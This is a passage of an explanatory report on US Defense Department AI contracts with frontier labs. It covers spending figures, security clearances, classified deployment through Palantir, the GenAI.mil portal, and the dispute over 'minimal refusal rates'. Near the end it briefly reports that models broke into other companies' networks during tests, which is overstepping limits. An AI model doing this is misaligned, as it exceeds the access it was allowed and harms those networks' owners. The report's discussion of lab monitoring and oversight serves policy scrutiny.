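DOD's obligations under OTAs grew from $1.8 billion in fiscal year 2016 to more than $18 billion in fiscal 2024, according to GAO. Most of the growth had happened by 2021, when obligations were nearly $17 billion after adjusting for inflation, including $3.4 billion for the Army's response to COVID-19. Prototype agreements accounted for 90 percent of OTA obligations from 2021 to 2024, or $56.3 billion of $62.9 billion.

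The starting obligations in the labs' agreements equal about 0.04 percent of the 2024 total. If DOD spent the full $800 million evenly over two years, the labs would receive $400 million a year, or about 2 percent of that total.

The largest AI software agreements are with companies that connect or host models. The Army's agreement with Palantir has a ceiling of $10 billion, 50 times the ceiling for any one lab. DOD planned to spend nearly $1.3 billion on the Maven Smart System through 2029, almost three times its original 2024 budget for the system. Google, Oracle, Microsoft and Amazon share a cloud-computing contract worth up to $9 billion. The Palantir and cloud figures are also upper limits, so actual spending may be lower.

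Denford and colleagues' figures show how quickly ceilings have outgrown commitments across the federal government:

| Contracts examined | Obligated | Potential value | Share obligated |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2016 to January 2022 | $261 million | $355 million | 74% |
| January 2022 to September 2023 | $675 million | $4.6 billion | 15% |
| September 2023 to March 2026 | $7.2 billion | $91.8 billion | 8% |

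DOD accounts for 98.9 percent of the potential value in the last group. The share falls partly because many of the newer contracts have had little time to receive money. The method depends on whether an official wrote "AI" in the contract's description, so it counts the full value of a large contract with a small AI component and misses AI purchases that are described vaguely.

DOD's budget requests contain much larger amounts, mostly for drones. For fiscal 2026 it asked for $13.4 billion for autonomy and autonomous systems, which had their own section in the budget for the first time, according to DefenseScoop's *Billions for new uncrewed systems and drone-killing tech*. About $12 billion of that was for aircraft, boats, submarines and ground vehicles, according to the figures in Defense Daily's *DoD Says Budget Request Includes $13 Billion For Autonomy And Related Systems*. Even this money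 is hard to track, because DOD scattered it through the budget, as Sherman (2025) describes in *Pentagon spreads autonomy funding across 348 budget lines in FY-26 request*.

The fiscal 2027 request was about four times as large. DOD asked for $53.6 billion for autonomy, drone platforms and contested logistics (supplying forces under attack), out of a total request of $1.5 trillion, according to DefenseScoop (2026). Nearly all the increase was for one office, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) put the amount for the group at $54.6 billion, up from $225.9 million the year before. The totals differ slightly, probably because officials grouped the programmes differently.

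Breaking Defense (2026) reported that most of the group's money depended on reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass budget measures by a simple majority. DOD wanted $350 billion through it. The Department of War's *DoW FY2027 Mandatory Funding Overview* assigns $102.5 billion of that to "Next Generation Technology and Autonomy", a category much broader than AI.

None of these lines is a budget for frontier models, but some of the drone money could reach the labs indirectly. Toh and Ayoub describe a $100 million contest, run partly by the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, for technology to direct swarms of drones. One successful entry planned to use an OpenAI model to turn commanders' spoken orders into instructions for the drones.

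### What the public figures miss

USAspending, the government's main public website for federal spending, leaves out OTAs, which probably explains why Harris and Cho found only one small Anthropic contract in the government's spending data. Poulson (2025), in *The U.S. Government silently disabled anonymous public access*, quotes a 2023 GAO finding that the public will lack complete information on OTAs until Congress adds them to the awards that agencies must report to the site.

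OTAs do appear in an older and less convenient source, the Federal Procurement Data System. In January 2025 Poulson found that opening OTA records there now required logging in to a government account, which meant giving a name and address and accepting monitoring. Two help-desk workers told him the change was intentional. The government restored anonymous access on 28 January. The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs both sites, had not explained the change when Poulson updated his article that morning.

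Even a complete list of OTAs would not always show who received the money. About half of DOD's prototype spending from 2021 to 2024 went through consortia, and the database often lists only the organisation that manages the consortium. One such manager, Advanced Technology International, is listed as the recipient of $15.5 billion, most of which it passed on to consortium members. An AI company could be among those members without appearing in a search for its name.

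Payments for models inside other products are harder still to find. *A Guide to the Pentagon’s Dance With Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) explains that Claude's wide use in DOD came from the partnership with Palantir, not from the $200 million pilot. The published totals for Maven do not show how much of the money Palantir passed on to Anthropic. Anthropic may well have earned more this way than from its own agreement with CDAO, but the public figures are not detailed enough to confirm this.

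Cloud contracts also make AI spending hard to identify. HigherGov's *HC105023D0002 W519TC25FA214* records a $3.7 million order that Google won under the joint cloud contract in September 2025. A customer can use such an order for storage, computing or access to AI models, and the published total is not broken down by use.

Other parts of DOD make their own agreements with labs. U.S. Cyber Command, which conducts military operations in computer networks, signed a one-year OTA with OpenAI in October 2025 for "AI platform training". It committed the full $3.5 million immediately, according to HigherGov's *HB00012690001*. That is more than HigherGov shows as committed under OpenAI's $200 million agreement.

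Toh and Ayoub note that the parts of DOD with intelligence missions may classify some or all of their AI spending. DOD also keeps its inventories of AI systems secret. The most sensitive uses are the most likely to be missing from the public figures, so those figures may be least reliable for the work that most worries critics.

Spending can also be low when use is heavy. In September 2025, GSA (2025) announced that federal agencies could get xAI's Grok models for $0.42 per organisation. An agency could have thousands of people using Grok every day and pay only that amount. xAI presumably hoped that agencies would pay more once they were used to the product.

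DOD did not disclose the prices of its May 2026 agreements for classified networks. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Google, Nvidia and other tech titans sign AI deal with the Pentagon* (2026), OpenAI said its part of the announcement referred to the agreement it had made earlier that year. Adding the May agreements to the 2025 awards would therefore count OpenAI twice.

Congress knew little more. In a July 2026 letter to Hegseth, Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) wrote that DOD had provided virtually no details of the eight contracts. She asked for the full text of each one, including any changes either side proposed during negotiations.

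### Who has leverage over whom

The known sums are very small relative to the leading labs' revenue. Anthropic's revenue grew about fivefold between the end of December 2025 and June 2026, according to the law firm Cravath (2026). At the June rate, the company took in $2 million every 22 minutes and $200 million in about a day and a half. OpenAI was smaller when it signed its agreement, with revenue running at $10 billion a year, but the full $200 million ceiling still equalled only about a week of revenue.

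Threatening to withhold the money therefore gave DOD little leverage over these companies. With about $2 million committed to each lab, DOD could also leave any of the agreements without losing much money. But leaving Anthropic was difficult because military users depended on software that ran on Claude, so the amount DOD pays a lab is a poor guide to how much it needs the lab.

This argument has limits, because a lab may also earn unpublished sums through Palantir and the cloud companies. A lab that expects AI to take a growing share of a trillion-dollar defence budget might also accept unwelcome terms now to keep its chance of winning future orders. A smaller company has more reason to do so. Reflection AI had not released a model when DOD chose it for the classified networks, so the agreement gave it a credential it could not yet get from customers.

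DOD's stronger leverage comes from competition between suppliers and from its power to affect a company's other business. It used that power when it declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Michael said the department wanted more suppliers after that dispute. Warren's letter cites a New York Times report that officials also hoped the May agreements would push Anthropic to drop its objections to the military's terms. Adding suppliers serves both aims because it makes any one lab easier to replace.

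Until early 2026 the labs had very unequal bargaining positions on classified work. Google, OpenAI and xAI had agreements with the same ceiling as Anthropic's, but in early March the military was not yet using their models on classified systems. Anthropic's models had reached those systems first, through its partnership with Palantir.

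## Clearances for people, companies and networks

Anthropic owed its head start on classified networks to Palantir, which already had the government's approval to run software there. News reports tend to use "clearance" for this kind of approval and two others. The government clears people to see secrets, clears companies to do classified work, and authorises computer systems to hold classified data. A lab can use a partner's approved system long before it has many cleared staff of its own. Its model may then run on a classified network while hardly anyone at the lab is allowed to know what it is used for.

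### Clearing a person

Most people who need a clearance to work for a defence contractor get it from the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which is part of DOD. They cannot apply on their own, so an employer with classified work has to put them forward. The applicant fills in a long form about past addresses, finances and foreign contacts, and investigators check the answers. An official then decides whether to trust the applicant with secret or top secret information, a step known as adjudication. Even a cleared person needs a work-related reason to see a given piece of classified information.

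DCSA told an industry committee in 2026 that the whole process took 243 days on average for a first Top Secret clearance and 197 days for a Secret one, according to ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site for cleared workers. Other official figures look much better because they leave out the slowest cases or count only part of the process:

| What the figure covers | Secret | Top Secret |
|---|---|---|
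| Contractors' staff, whole process, all cases | 197 days | 243 days |
| Whole government, whole process, fastest 90 percent of cases | 92 days | 205 days |
| DCSA's investigations only, fastest 90 percent of cases | 40 days | 60 days |

The middle row comes from the *TW 2.0 Quarterly Progress Review (FY26-Q2)* and the bottom row from the following quarter's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report*, both by the Performance Accountability Council, which oversees vetting across the government. The top row is the best guide for an AI lab. Times for the intelligence agencies are less certain, because a review cited by GAO found that several of them had recorded theirs inaccurately.

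Adjudication takes 126 of the 243 days for a Top Secret clearance, longer than the investigation. DCSA's backlog of pending investigations grew from about 98,000 in January 2026 to more than 152,000 in the third fiscal quarter, which ended in June.

With an eight-month wait, a researcher who applies for a clearance when a new model comes out may not get it until after the lab has replaced that model. DCSA can accept an existing clearance in about two days when someone moves within DOD, so a lab that needs cleared staff quickly has good reason to hire people who already have clearances, such as former officers. Clearances normally go only to US citizens, which excludes many of the researchers the labs have recruited from abroad.

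### Clearing a company

Despite its name, a facility clearance applies to a whole company. The rules are in part 117 of title 32 of the Code of Federal Regulations. A company cannot apply for a clearance itself. A government contracting office or a company that already holds a clearance must sponsor it, according to *Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information* in the eCFR, the government's online text of the rule. The sponsor can act as soon as the company needs classified information, even during a competition for a contract.

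The company must be American, be located in the United States and have a record of honest dealing. Its senior manager, its security officer and the official who guards against insider threats must all hold personal clearances. DCSA processes a parent company and its subsidiary separately, so xAI does not automatically share any clearance that SpaceX holds.

DCSA also checks for foreign ownership, control or influence. If it finds that a company is under foreign control, it must treat that company as ineligible until protective measures are in place, according to eCFR. The test covers any power to influence how the company is run, so a small foreign investor with a veto on the board could put the company's clearance at risk. AI labs raise very large sums from investors around the world, and to pass the test they may have to restrict some investors' rights.

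In May 2026 DOD proposed extending this test to noncommercial defence contracts worth $5 million or more, even if they involve no classified information, according to Arnold & Porter's *DOD Extends Foreign Ownership, Control, or Influence Disclosure Requirements to Unclassified Contracts* (2026). The Federal Register's *Mitigating Risks Related to Foreign Ownership, Control, or Influence* (2026) invited comments until 6 July. The rule might not affect the labs much, because it exempts commercial purchases and would amend the rules for standard defence contracts, which do not automatically apply to OTAs.

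DCSA does not publish an average time for a facility clearance. *Getting a Facility Clearance*, Jones's guide on a job site for cleared workers, collects the figures DCSA does publish. Once DCSA accepts a sponsor's request, the company has 20 days to send its ownership documents and forms, and 45 days to send its managers' fingerprints and applications. DCSA returns 67 percent of packages as incomplete. It issued 1,132 facility clearances in fiscal 2025 and had 247 cases pending. Anthropic's 18 months of vetting is one of the few public figures for an AI lab and may not be typical.

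A company's clearance has no expiry date, but DCSA can invalidate it. The company then cannot win new classified contracts, although it can continue existing ones if the customer agrees. DCSA invalidated clearances 24 times in fiscal 2025 and revoked none. The supply-chain risk designation that DOD used against Anthropic is a separate power.

### Approving the system

A cleared company with cleared staff still cannot put a model on a military network until officials approve the system that runs it. For cloud services, approval usually starts with the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), a government-wide scheme in which assessors test a service against a standard list of security controls. Agencies can then reuse the results.

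DOD adds its own requirements, which get stricter at each impact level. The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which runs much of the department's computing, decides whether a cloud service meets them. The official responsible for a particular system must then accept the remaining security risk by signing an authority to operate.

A lab working alone would have to build or rent isolated data centres, staff them with cleared people and take the whole system through testing. Putting a model inside a system that has already passed is much easier.

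In November 2024, Anthropic and Palantir said that users would reach Claude through Palantir's AI Platform, which Palantir's customers use to apply models to their own data. Claude ran on SageMaker, an accredited Amazon service for hosting models, inside a Palantir environment that already had IL6 accreditation. Palantir and AWS were among a limited number of companies with that accreditation from DISA.

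OpenAI had a similar route through Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models as a service in its government cloud. Microsoft said in 2025 that the government had authorised the service for secret and top secret data, so in principle OpenAI's models could have been on classified networks well before 2026.

### How Claude came to be alone on classified networks

But Claude was still the only model in the military's classified systems in February 2026, according to Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026). This was most likely because military offices had made little or no use of Microsoft's service for classified work. Approval lets an office order a cloud service, but somebody still has to connect it to the office's data and fit it into daily work. Palantir had done this for Claude in Maven, which the combatant commands already used.

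Quality may have mattered too. Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment* (2026) quotes a senior official as saying that rival models "are just behind" in specialised government uses. Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026) reports that people across the government widely considered Anthropic's tools better than its competitors'. But some of that lead probably came from Anthropic being there first, which gave it more time to adapt its models to classified work.

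DOD seems to have wanted more than one supplier. According to MeriTalk, Michael said at a conference in March that the department had invited four labs so that it could present all of their models to its users. The 2025 agreements gave it four labs to choose from, but to reach secret networks, each model still needed an approved system to run on and an integrator or military office willing to do the work.

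### The eight agreements of May 2026

DOD meant its agreements of 1 May 2026 to end this dependence. The department first named seven companies and added Oracle a few hours later. The announcement permits "lawful operational use", the kind of wording that Anthropic had refused to accept without exceptions.

Breaking Defense reported that the eight companies' AI was now approved for IL6 and IL7, but DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* noted that some companies might still be on an expedited path to authorisation. The Pentagon did not answer DefenseScoop's questions, and it gave no date for when the models would arrive on classified networks.

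DOD did not say which of the eight were already under contract and which were still settling terms. OpenAI and xAI were almost certainly under contract, since xAI had agreed to classified use on 23 February and OpenAI on 27 February. Biddle reports that Google also reached a follow-up agreement for classified networks after the break with Anthropic, but does not give the date. The status of the other five is less clear. Amazon and Microsoft already ran classified clouds for the government, but that does not mean they had signed this agreement.

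Michael told reporters in September that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better than Anthropic" and found Grok much faster than either, according to Vincent. He was defending his own department's decision and gave no test results, so this is weak evidence of quality. Maven's switch was complete months before he spoke, so it took about half a year at most from the February agreements. Anthropic's company clearance alone took three times as long. Maven probably moved quickly because Palantir could put different models into an environment that officials had already approved.

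Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon policy adviser now at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told DefenseScoop that the agreements were "long overdue". She thought Anthropic's early work on classified networks had made it easier for the other companies to follow. She also expected users to learn more from having several models, because they could compare how the models answer and behave.

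### Objections to xAI

The strongest public objections concerned xAI. Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) wrote to Hegseth on 15 March about DOD's decision to let the company into classified systems. She said the department had reportedly done so despite concerns at the National Security Agency and the General Services Administration. She pointed out that Grok had given users advice on committing murders and terrorist attacks, and had produced antisemitic content and child sexual abuse material. Her office (2026) added that a leak from Grok could reveal military plans and endanger service members.

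Warren raised two different problems: the model might leak information, and it might give harmful or wrong answers. The approvals for companies and systems are meant to prevent leaks, and a copy of Grok on an isolated network has no ordinary connection to the public version. But the model could still show one user information that only another user should see. The approvals offer much less protection against harmful or wrong answers. A model that gives dangerous advice to the public could do the same on a secure network unless someone has changed or filtered it.

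The Pentagon responded publicly by welcoming xAI as one of America's "national champion" AI companies, according to the entertainment site Attack of the Fanboy. This response addresses neither problem. The National Security Agency's review of Grok is classified, so outsiders cannot tell how serious the agency's concerns were or whether xAI has dealt with them.

### GenAI.mil, the unclassified portal

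Far more people use frontier models on DOD's unclassified portal than on its classified networks. Michael said that the department had 80,000 AI users in December 2025, when GenAI.mil opened, and that the portal had 1.5 million by June, according to DefenseScoop (2026). Most of the growth came in the first two months, when the portal reached 1.1 million users, according to Breaking Defense's *ChatGPT will be available to 3 million military users on GenAI.mil* (2026). It took another five months to add about 600,000.

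These figures count people who have used the portal, so they are weak evidence of how often or how well people use it. Some people had to use it. One official told Vincent that staff could not bring work into the official's office unless they had run it through AI at least once. Cameron Stanley, the head of CDAO, said the portal supported more than 100,000 custom agents, according to ExecutiveGov (2026). DOD renamed his office the Super Intelligence Office in November 2026 but kept its programmes, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (2026).

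ChatGPT Mil, the version DOD added in August, lets staff upload files, organise work into projects and build custom versions of the chatbot for repeated tasks such as filling in travel forms, as Vincent reported. Officials had planned to add Claude too, but the dispute with Anthropic ended that plan.

Unclassified approval was no quicker than classified approval. DOD announced in February that ChatGPT would join GenAI.mil, its unclassified portal. By June, OpenAI expected it to arrive in "early July" (Konkel and Kelley, 2026, *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in 'early July', OpenAI says*), but it arrived at the end of August. OpenAI's models may therefore have reached Maven's classified users before users of the unclassified portal. The delay may have been partly because DOD had to prepare ChatGPT for up to three million people.

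DOD wants the same portal on all its networks eventually. Andrew Mapes, a senior CDAO official, told Federal News Network that the department planned to extend GenAI.mil to IL6 and IL7 and open it to anyone with a military identity card, including civilians and contractors. Many more people could then use a frontier model for classified work without going through Maven.

### What clearance does not test

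Investigators assess whether a person might betray secrets, DCSA examines who controls a company, and system assessors look for ways that data could leak or an attacker could get in. None of these approvals involves a thorough check of whether a model's answers are right, so a model that invents a ship in a summary of intelligence reports could pass all of them.

DOD tests models before it uses them, but outsiders know little about how. When the department signed its first agreements with the labs in 2025, experts told DefenseScoop it was unclear how DOD would make sure the models were safe for military use. After the May agreements, Kahn said DOD would have to train users to resist automation bias, the tendency to leave too much to a machine. A security approval could make this bias worse if users take it as a sign that a model's answers are reliable.

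The system also has limits in protecting secrets. DCSA oversees 90 to 95 percent of the federal government's classified contracts, according to GAO's *Industrial Security* (2026). In fiscal 2025 it carried out more than 4,600 security reviews with about 470 staff and recorded 815 violations that could reasonably have led to the loss or exposure of classified information. That is about one violation for every 15 of the 12,500 cleared facilities DCSA says it oversees (*What DCSA Actually Does*). GAO also found that the agency lacked the tools to spot the most important regional trends in its data.

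### What the labs can see

Secrecy is a particular problem for AI because labs learn about their models by watching how customers use them. On a commercial service, a lab's safety staff can look for misuse and study failures. To do this on a classified network, they need clearances, a reason to see the information and access to the system's records, and they may have none of these.

According to Biddle, Bloomberg News asked Amodei whether the military had used Anthropic's tools in a US airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren on the first day of the Iran war, and he said he did not know. The Wall Street Journal had reported that US Central Command used Anthropic's models in the campaign, including to identify targets. Amodei's answer fits the district court's finding that Anthropic could not read DOD's prompts.

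An earlier dispute was about the US raid that captured Nicolás Maduro, Venezuela's president. Axios reported that the Pentagon said an Anthropic executive had raised concerns about Claude's use in the raid, and that Anthropic denied this. Officials argued that the military could not work with a supplier that wanted to debate individual operations. That is a reasonable objection to debate during an operation, when a delay could get people killed, but a weaker one to reviews afterwards, which could help a lab find faults without giving it a veto.

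In defending its February agreement, OpenAI argued that it would be better able to see how its models are used, because they would run only in the cloud and its own cleared staff would be involved. A cloud model is easier to monitor and update than one installed on a drone, and OpenAI can run its own safety filters alongside it. The agreement also lets OpenAI place engineers with military commands, where they should see at least some of the work directly.

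Cloud deployment does not by itself let a lab see what users ask, however; Claude also ran in a cloud, and Anthropic could not see this. The agreement must also give the lab's staff access to the records. OpenAI's February amendment has a section called "System Oversight" that may settle whether its staff have that access, but the government blacked out all of it. The contract documents that The Intercept has received for Google and xAI have no such section. This is weak evidence about those companies' classified work, because the government had not yet released their classified agreements.

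Cleared staff are a more convincing answer, but they can pass on only part of what they learn. Suppose an OpenAI engineer at a regional command sees the model repeatedly confuse two types of vehicle in classified reports. The engineer could tell the military users and any cleared colleagues who need to know. But the researchers who train the next model could hear about it only if someone could describe the fault without revealing anything classified.

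## What the 2025 agreements require of each side

Under its agreements with the AI labs, CDAO buys advice as well as software. Each lab must build prototypes for the military, comment on DOD's plans for AI, brief officials on where the technology is heading, and forecast the dangers of its own future models. In return, DOD pays the lab and can brief it on military missions and threats.

The public first saw these terms in September 2026, when The Intercept reported on more than 400 pages of contract documents it had obtained by suing under the Freedom of Information Act. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, which helped with the lawsuit, posted the documents online. They include the original agreements with all four labs and some later modifications (signed amendments), but the government blacked out large parts. It had released only one document about classified networks, an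 OpenAI modification of 27 February 2026, and still owed The Intercept the equivalent documents for the other labs.

In 2024 The Intercept filed a separate lawsuit accusing OpenAI of using the site's copyrighted articles to train ChatGPT, and the case was still going on when its reporting on the contract appeared. The lawsuit is a reason to treat the site's commentary on OpenAI with some care, but the reporting quotes the contract, and readers can check the quotations against the posted documents.

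### Terms common to all four labs

The agreements call for prototypes that "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". Biddle lists uses ranging from "warfighting" and automated decisions to logistics and intelligence. This purpose is broad enough to cover almost anything DOD does, which could make it hard to say when a prototype is finished and ready for a production award.

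All four agreements have an "information sharing" provision. It allows DOD to give a lab three kinds of information: test data based on military tasks, briefings on operations and threats, and DOD's plans for adopting AI. The test data might be several hundred intelligence reports, with questions that analysts have already answered. A lab could use them to measure how often its model gets military questions wrong, which it can't learn from public tests. The briefings are meant to "inform development / release of technologies", so what a lab learns from the military could affect the models it releases to everyone else.

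The labs have to provide access to their best language models and give feedback on DOD's AI strategy. They must also brief officials on how well the models perform, what people are likely to use them for and which trends the labs expect. Each lab's engineers and policy experts take part in tabletop exercises, where they talk through an imagined situation and decide what they would do. One exercise might involve a model that mistakes a civilian aircraft for a military one. The labs also train military staff, partly through presentations at technical meetings.

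As Biddle describes the provision, the labs agreed to give DOD their advice, and it allows but doesn't require DOD to share its information with them. A lab that hears about DOD's plans early still has a commercial advantage over companies outside the programme, because it can start building what the department will want next.

The most unusual shared duty is "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises". The labs have to help DOD think up possible threats and predict what could go wrong with models they have not yet released, even though they will later want to sell those models to DOD.

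Public statements in 2025 revealed little of this. Washington Technology's *Pentagon awards multiple companies $200M contracts for AI tools* (2025) reported that the labs would provide advanced AI for national security problems. One hint came a month earlier, when Breaking Defense (2025) quoted Katrina Mulligan, OpenAI's national security lead, as saying that CDAO was creating a framework for using the company's expertise.

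### Google's extra duties

Google's agreement also requires it to lead several seminars on "responsible AI" and to brief DOD, in both classified and unclassified settings, on the "AI tactics and techniques of adversaries". Google may know things about foreign hackers that DOD does not, because it defends its own services against them. But it also sells AI to the military, and frightening accounts of what rivals can do help sales. The other labs may have similar duties in the parts of their agreements that the government blacked out.

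Sophia Goodfriend, a University of Cambridge researcher who studies military uses of data and machine learning, told Biddle that the papers seemed to be the first to show in detail how closely the labs and the Pentagon work together. She also thought the papers cast doubt on the limits Anthropic and OpenAI say they set on autonomous weapons, because both companies had earlier signed contracts that mention "autonomous systems".

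Her first point is well supported, but the second is weaker. The contracts name autonomous systems, along with intelligence analysis and cybersecurity, as areas where DOD hopes to improve the models. Autonomous systems can include an unarmed supply drone or a program that patches computers without supervision. Anthropic's limit concerned lethal autonomous warfare, so a lab could work on many autonomous systems without breaking it.

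### How the agreements grew

Later modifications to the agreements added deliverables, but the government redacted their descriptions, citing military secrecy and the companies' confidentiality. Anthropic and DOD fell out while negotiating a modification that would have covered classified networks.

OpenAI's modification of 27 February provides for company engineers to work alongside government staff and help them install and use the models. The engineers can be sent to "warfighting support settings", including the combatant commands, which run US military operations in each region of the world. The clause permits these postings but is not evidence that any have happened.

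OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* gives these employees a second role. It says cleared engineers will help the government "with cleared safety and alignment researchers in the loop" (alignment research aims to make models behave as people intend). The clause on engineers, as Biddle reports it, is about helping the customer. The researchers' powers may be in the blacked-out "System Oversight" section, so it is unclear whether they can inspect records, report misuse or stop anything, or only give advice when asked.

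In July 2025, xAI also advertised staff with security clearances and "forward-deployed" engineers, who work at the customer's site, according to TechRepublic's *Four AI Powerhouses Land $200M Pentagon Contracts to ‘Support US Warfighters’*. *A Tale of Three Contracts*, by the blogger thezvi, says Anthropic had such engineers too and that they could monitor what users asked Claude. This seems to conflict with the district court's finding that Anthropic could not read DOD's prompts. The court's finding is better evidence, since the blogger had not seen the contract. They could both be true if an engineer with a clearance sometimes saw queries on site but could not send them back to the company.

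### The dispute over "minimal refusal rates"

AI labs train their models to refuse some requests. These refusals matter more on a classified network, because they still work when the lab cannot see what users are doing.

One of the released papers describes a modification, labelled P00003, that would have made refusals rare. It lists "Testing, Evaluation, and Refinement of OpenAI Mission Models" among OpenAI's required deliverables, and defines these models as "designed for national security use cases" with "minimal refusal rates".

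The paper does not give a target rate or explain which requests the models should stop refusing. DOD may have wanted a model that would summarise a captured bomb-making manual, which a public chatbot might decline to do. It may also have wanted help choosing targets. The Intercept reported that the public version of ChatGPT refused to rank enemy fighters for drone strikes. Heidy Khlaaf thought the phrase probably meant "little or no safeguards". She once worked on safety at OpenAI and is chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group that often criticises AI companies. She may be right, but any useful military model has to refuse less than a public one. Claude Gov still refused some requests, according to thezvi.

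OpenAI and DOD deny that the phrase was part of their final agreement. OpenAI spokesperson Nate Evans said the paper seemed to be an early draft from the department, and that the department had removed the wording after OpenAI rejected it.

The government's account changed several times. The Intercept had asked only for final, signed contracts, and none of the papers it received was marked as a draft. A Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon first confirmed that the paper was the signed version. Hours later, after the site contacted OpenAI, the lawyer withdrew the confirmation and said the Pentagon needed more time to investigate. A Pentagon official, Trevor Tiedeman, then suggested it might be a draft but said he was unsure what it was. He promised a full explanation, then stopped replying. Days later, the lawyer said it was not the final version and that the government would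 release the "correct document" at some point. By early December 2026, news outlets had not reported its release.

It is plausible that the government released a draft by mistake. Agencies sometimes release the wrong file, and both parties say that happened here. But both would also have reason to deny an embarrassing clause. OpenAI and the government signed a separate form on 6 February that indicates they had agreed to an expanded P00003, yet the only detailed text of P00003 that the government has released contains the disputed phrase. If OpenAI is right, there must be another version without the phrase, and releasing it would settle the question.

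DOD's denial is also narrower than OpenAI's. Evans said that OpenAI had never agreed to such wording, but a DOD spokesperson said that the phrase was not in "any active Department of War contract with OpenAI". That would be true even if the phrase had been in force for three weeks before the 27 February modification replaced it. The later modification has a section with the same heading about mission models, but the government blacked out its text.

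The companies' behaviour on the unclassified GenAI.mil portal gives OpenAI's account some support. Semafor's *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT* reported in February that Google and xAI had accepted an "all lawful use" clause and removed some restrictions from their models. OpenAI accepted the clause too, but kept ChatGPT's standard safeguards, so the model could still refuse requests. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* also describes safeguards in both the model and the platform. Since OpenAI kept refusals on the portal, it might well have objected to "minimal refusal rates" elsewhere. But ChatGPT and the mission models were separate products, and OpenAI could have treated them differently.

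DOD asked for a model that would rarely refuse, whichever version the two sides signed. OpenAI says the department proposed the wording.

### Sellers as advisers on risk

The contracts justify the risk-forecasting work by stating that AI labs have "advanced risk forecasting tradecraft" and can help DOD "avoid strategic surprise". This is reasonable because a lab can test a new model for months before anyone outside the company sees it. If the model is unusually good at breaking into computers, DOD would want to know before the release so that it could strengthen its networks.

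Labs do sometimes give warnings that hurt their own sales, but requiring them to forecast risks does little good if the buyer does not want to listen. Anthropic told a court that it had restricted the use of Claude because of its "unique understanding of Claude's risks and limitations", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sues US Government Over Supply Chain Risk Label*. DOD treated those restrictions as interference and broke with the company.

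Khlaaf told Biddle that the whole arrangement is a conflict of interest. She thinks the labs' forecasts have had little evidence and have focused on risks that suit the companies, such as an AI arms race or threats to human existence. A military that expects an arms race has a reason to buy AI faster, while more ordinary problems, such as a model inventing details in a report, are a reason to wait. Khlaaf would rather have independent experts assess the risks.

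Khlaaf also pointed to recent cases in which OpenAI's and Anthropic's models broke into other companies' networks during tests. She questioned whether companies that had let this happen were fit to help design safeguards. The break-ins are good evidence that labs can fail to predict what their own models will do. But the labs disclosed these cases themselves, which suggests that DOD needs a way to get such information from them.

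Her strongest claim is that labs are taking over "the arbitration of risk determinations with life-or-death consequences". The released terms do not go that far, because they make the labs advisers and leave the decisions to DOD. OpenAI described a similar role in principles it published in July 2026, where it wrote that companies should "help inform those decisions, not make them alone" (quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). But if DOD cannot check what a lab tells it, the lab's advice may determine the decision anyway.

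There are reasons to doubt that DOD can check the models. Soon after the 2025 awards, Khlaaf noted that the department had recently halved the office that independently tests weapons and other systems, according to AI Now Institute's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead*. She also said that proper testing normally takes much longer than DOD had taken over the four awards. DefenseScoop asked CDAO whether it had vetted the models before the awards and did not get a full answer. Incomplete vetting at that stage would be less serious than it sounds, because a prototype agreement is partly a way to find out whether something works. Testing matters most before soldiers rely on a model, and a smaller test office makes that testing harder too.

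Having four labs helps DOD learn about flaws in their models, because each lab has every reason to report its rivals' weaknesses. Google, for example, would gain from telling DOD about a weakness in ChatGPT. But all the labs gain if the military uses more AI, so they are poor judges of whether it should use a language model for a particular job. The Brennan Center warned in March 2026 that industry leaders were gaining influence over the buying, testing and oversight of technologies in which they have a financial stake. Three watchdog groups made a similar complaint in November, when they sued DOD over a study of future warfare that Elon Musk, the head of SpaceX, helps direct, according to MeriTalk's *Watchdogs Sue Pentagon to Halt Project Meridian Until Legal Compliance*.

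Ordinary procurement rules deal with this problem by limiting when a company can compete for work it helped the government plan. Under an OTA, DOD and the labs would have to negotiate any such limit themselves.

DOD could also weaken its own checks by sharing too much test data. A lab that trains a model on the department's test questions can get a high score without making the model better at the job. DOD would need to keep some questions secret from the labs and run those tests itself.

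## Who decides what the model may be used for

The labs' advice does not bind DOD. A binding limit on how the military uses a model has to come from the law, the contract, or the model and the software around it. Anthropic and DOD fell out over whether a contract could forbid uses that the law allows.

### Three places for a limit

Congress can change a statute, a president can change an executive order, and DOD can rewrite its own directives. If someone breaks one of these rules on a classified network, the users, their commanders and military lawyers are the most likely to notice. Inspectors general and congressional committees may find out later. A court can order the military to stop, and Congress can withhold money, but a citizen has to learn what happened before suing.

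A contract changes only when both sides sign an amendment. The lab has to notice any breach itself, and Anthropic had little chance of doing so without access to DOD's prompts. Cleared engineers on site might see a breach. In March 2026, six senators wrote to OpenAI, xAI and Amazon's cloud business to ask whether such staff had any way to alert company leaders who lacked clearances (Office of Senator Warner, 2026). The senators also asked whether the contracts limited what the companies could tell Congress. A lab that finds a breach can usually end the agreement, but that would not have disabled the copies of Claude that DOD had already installed.

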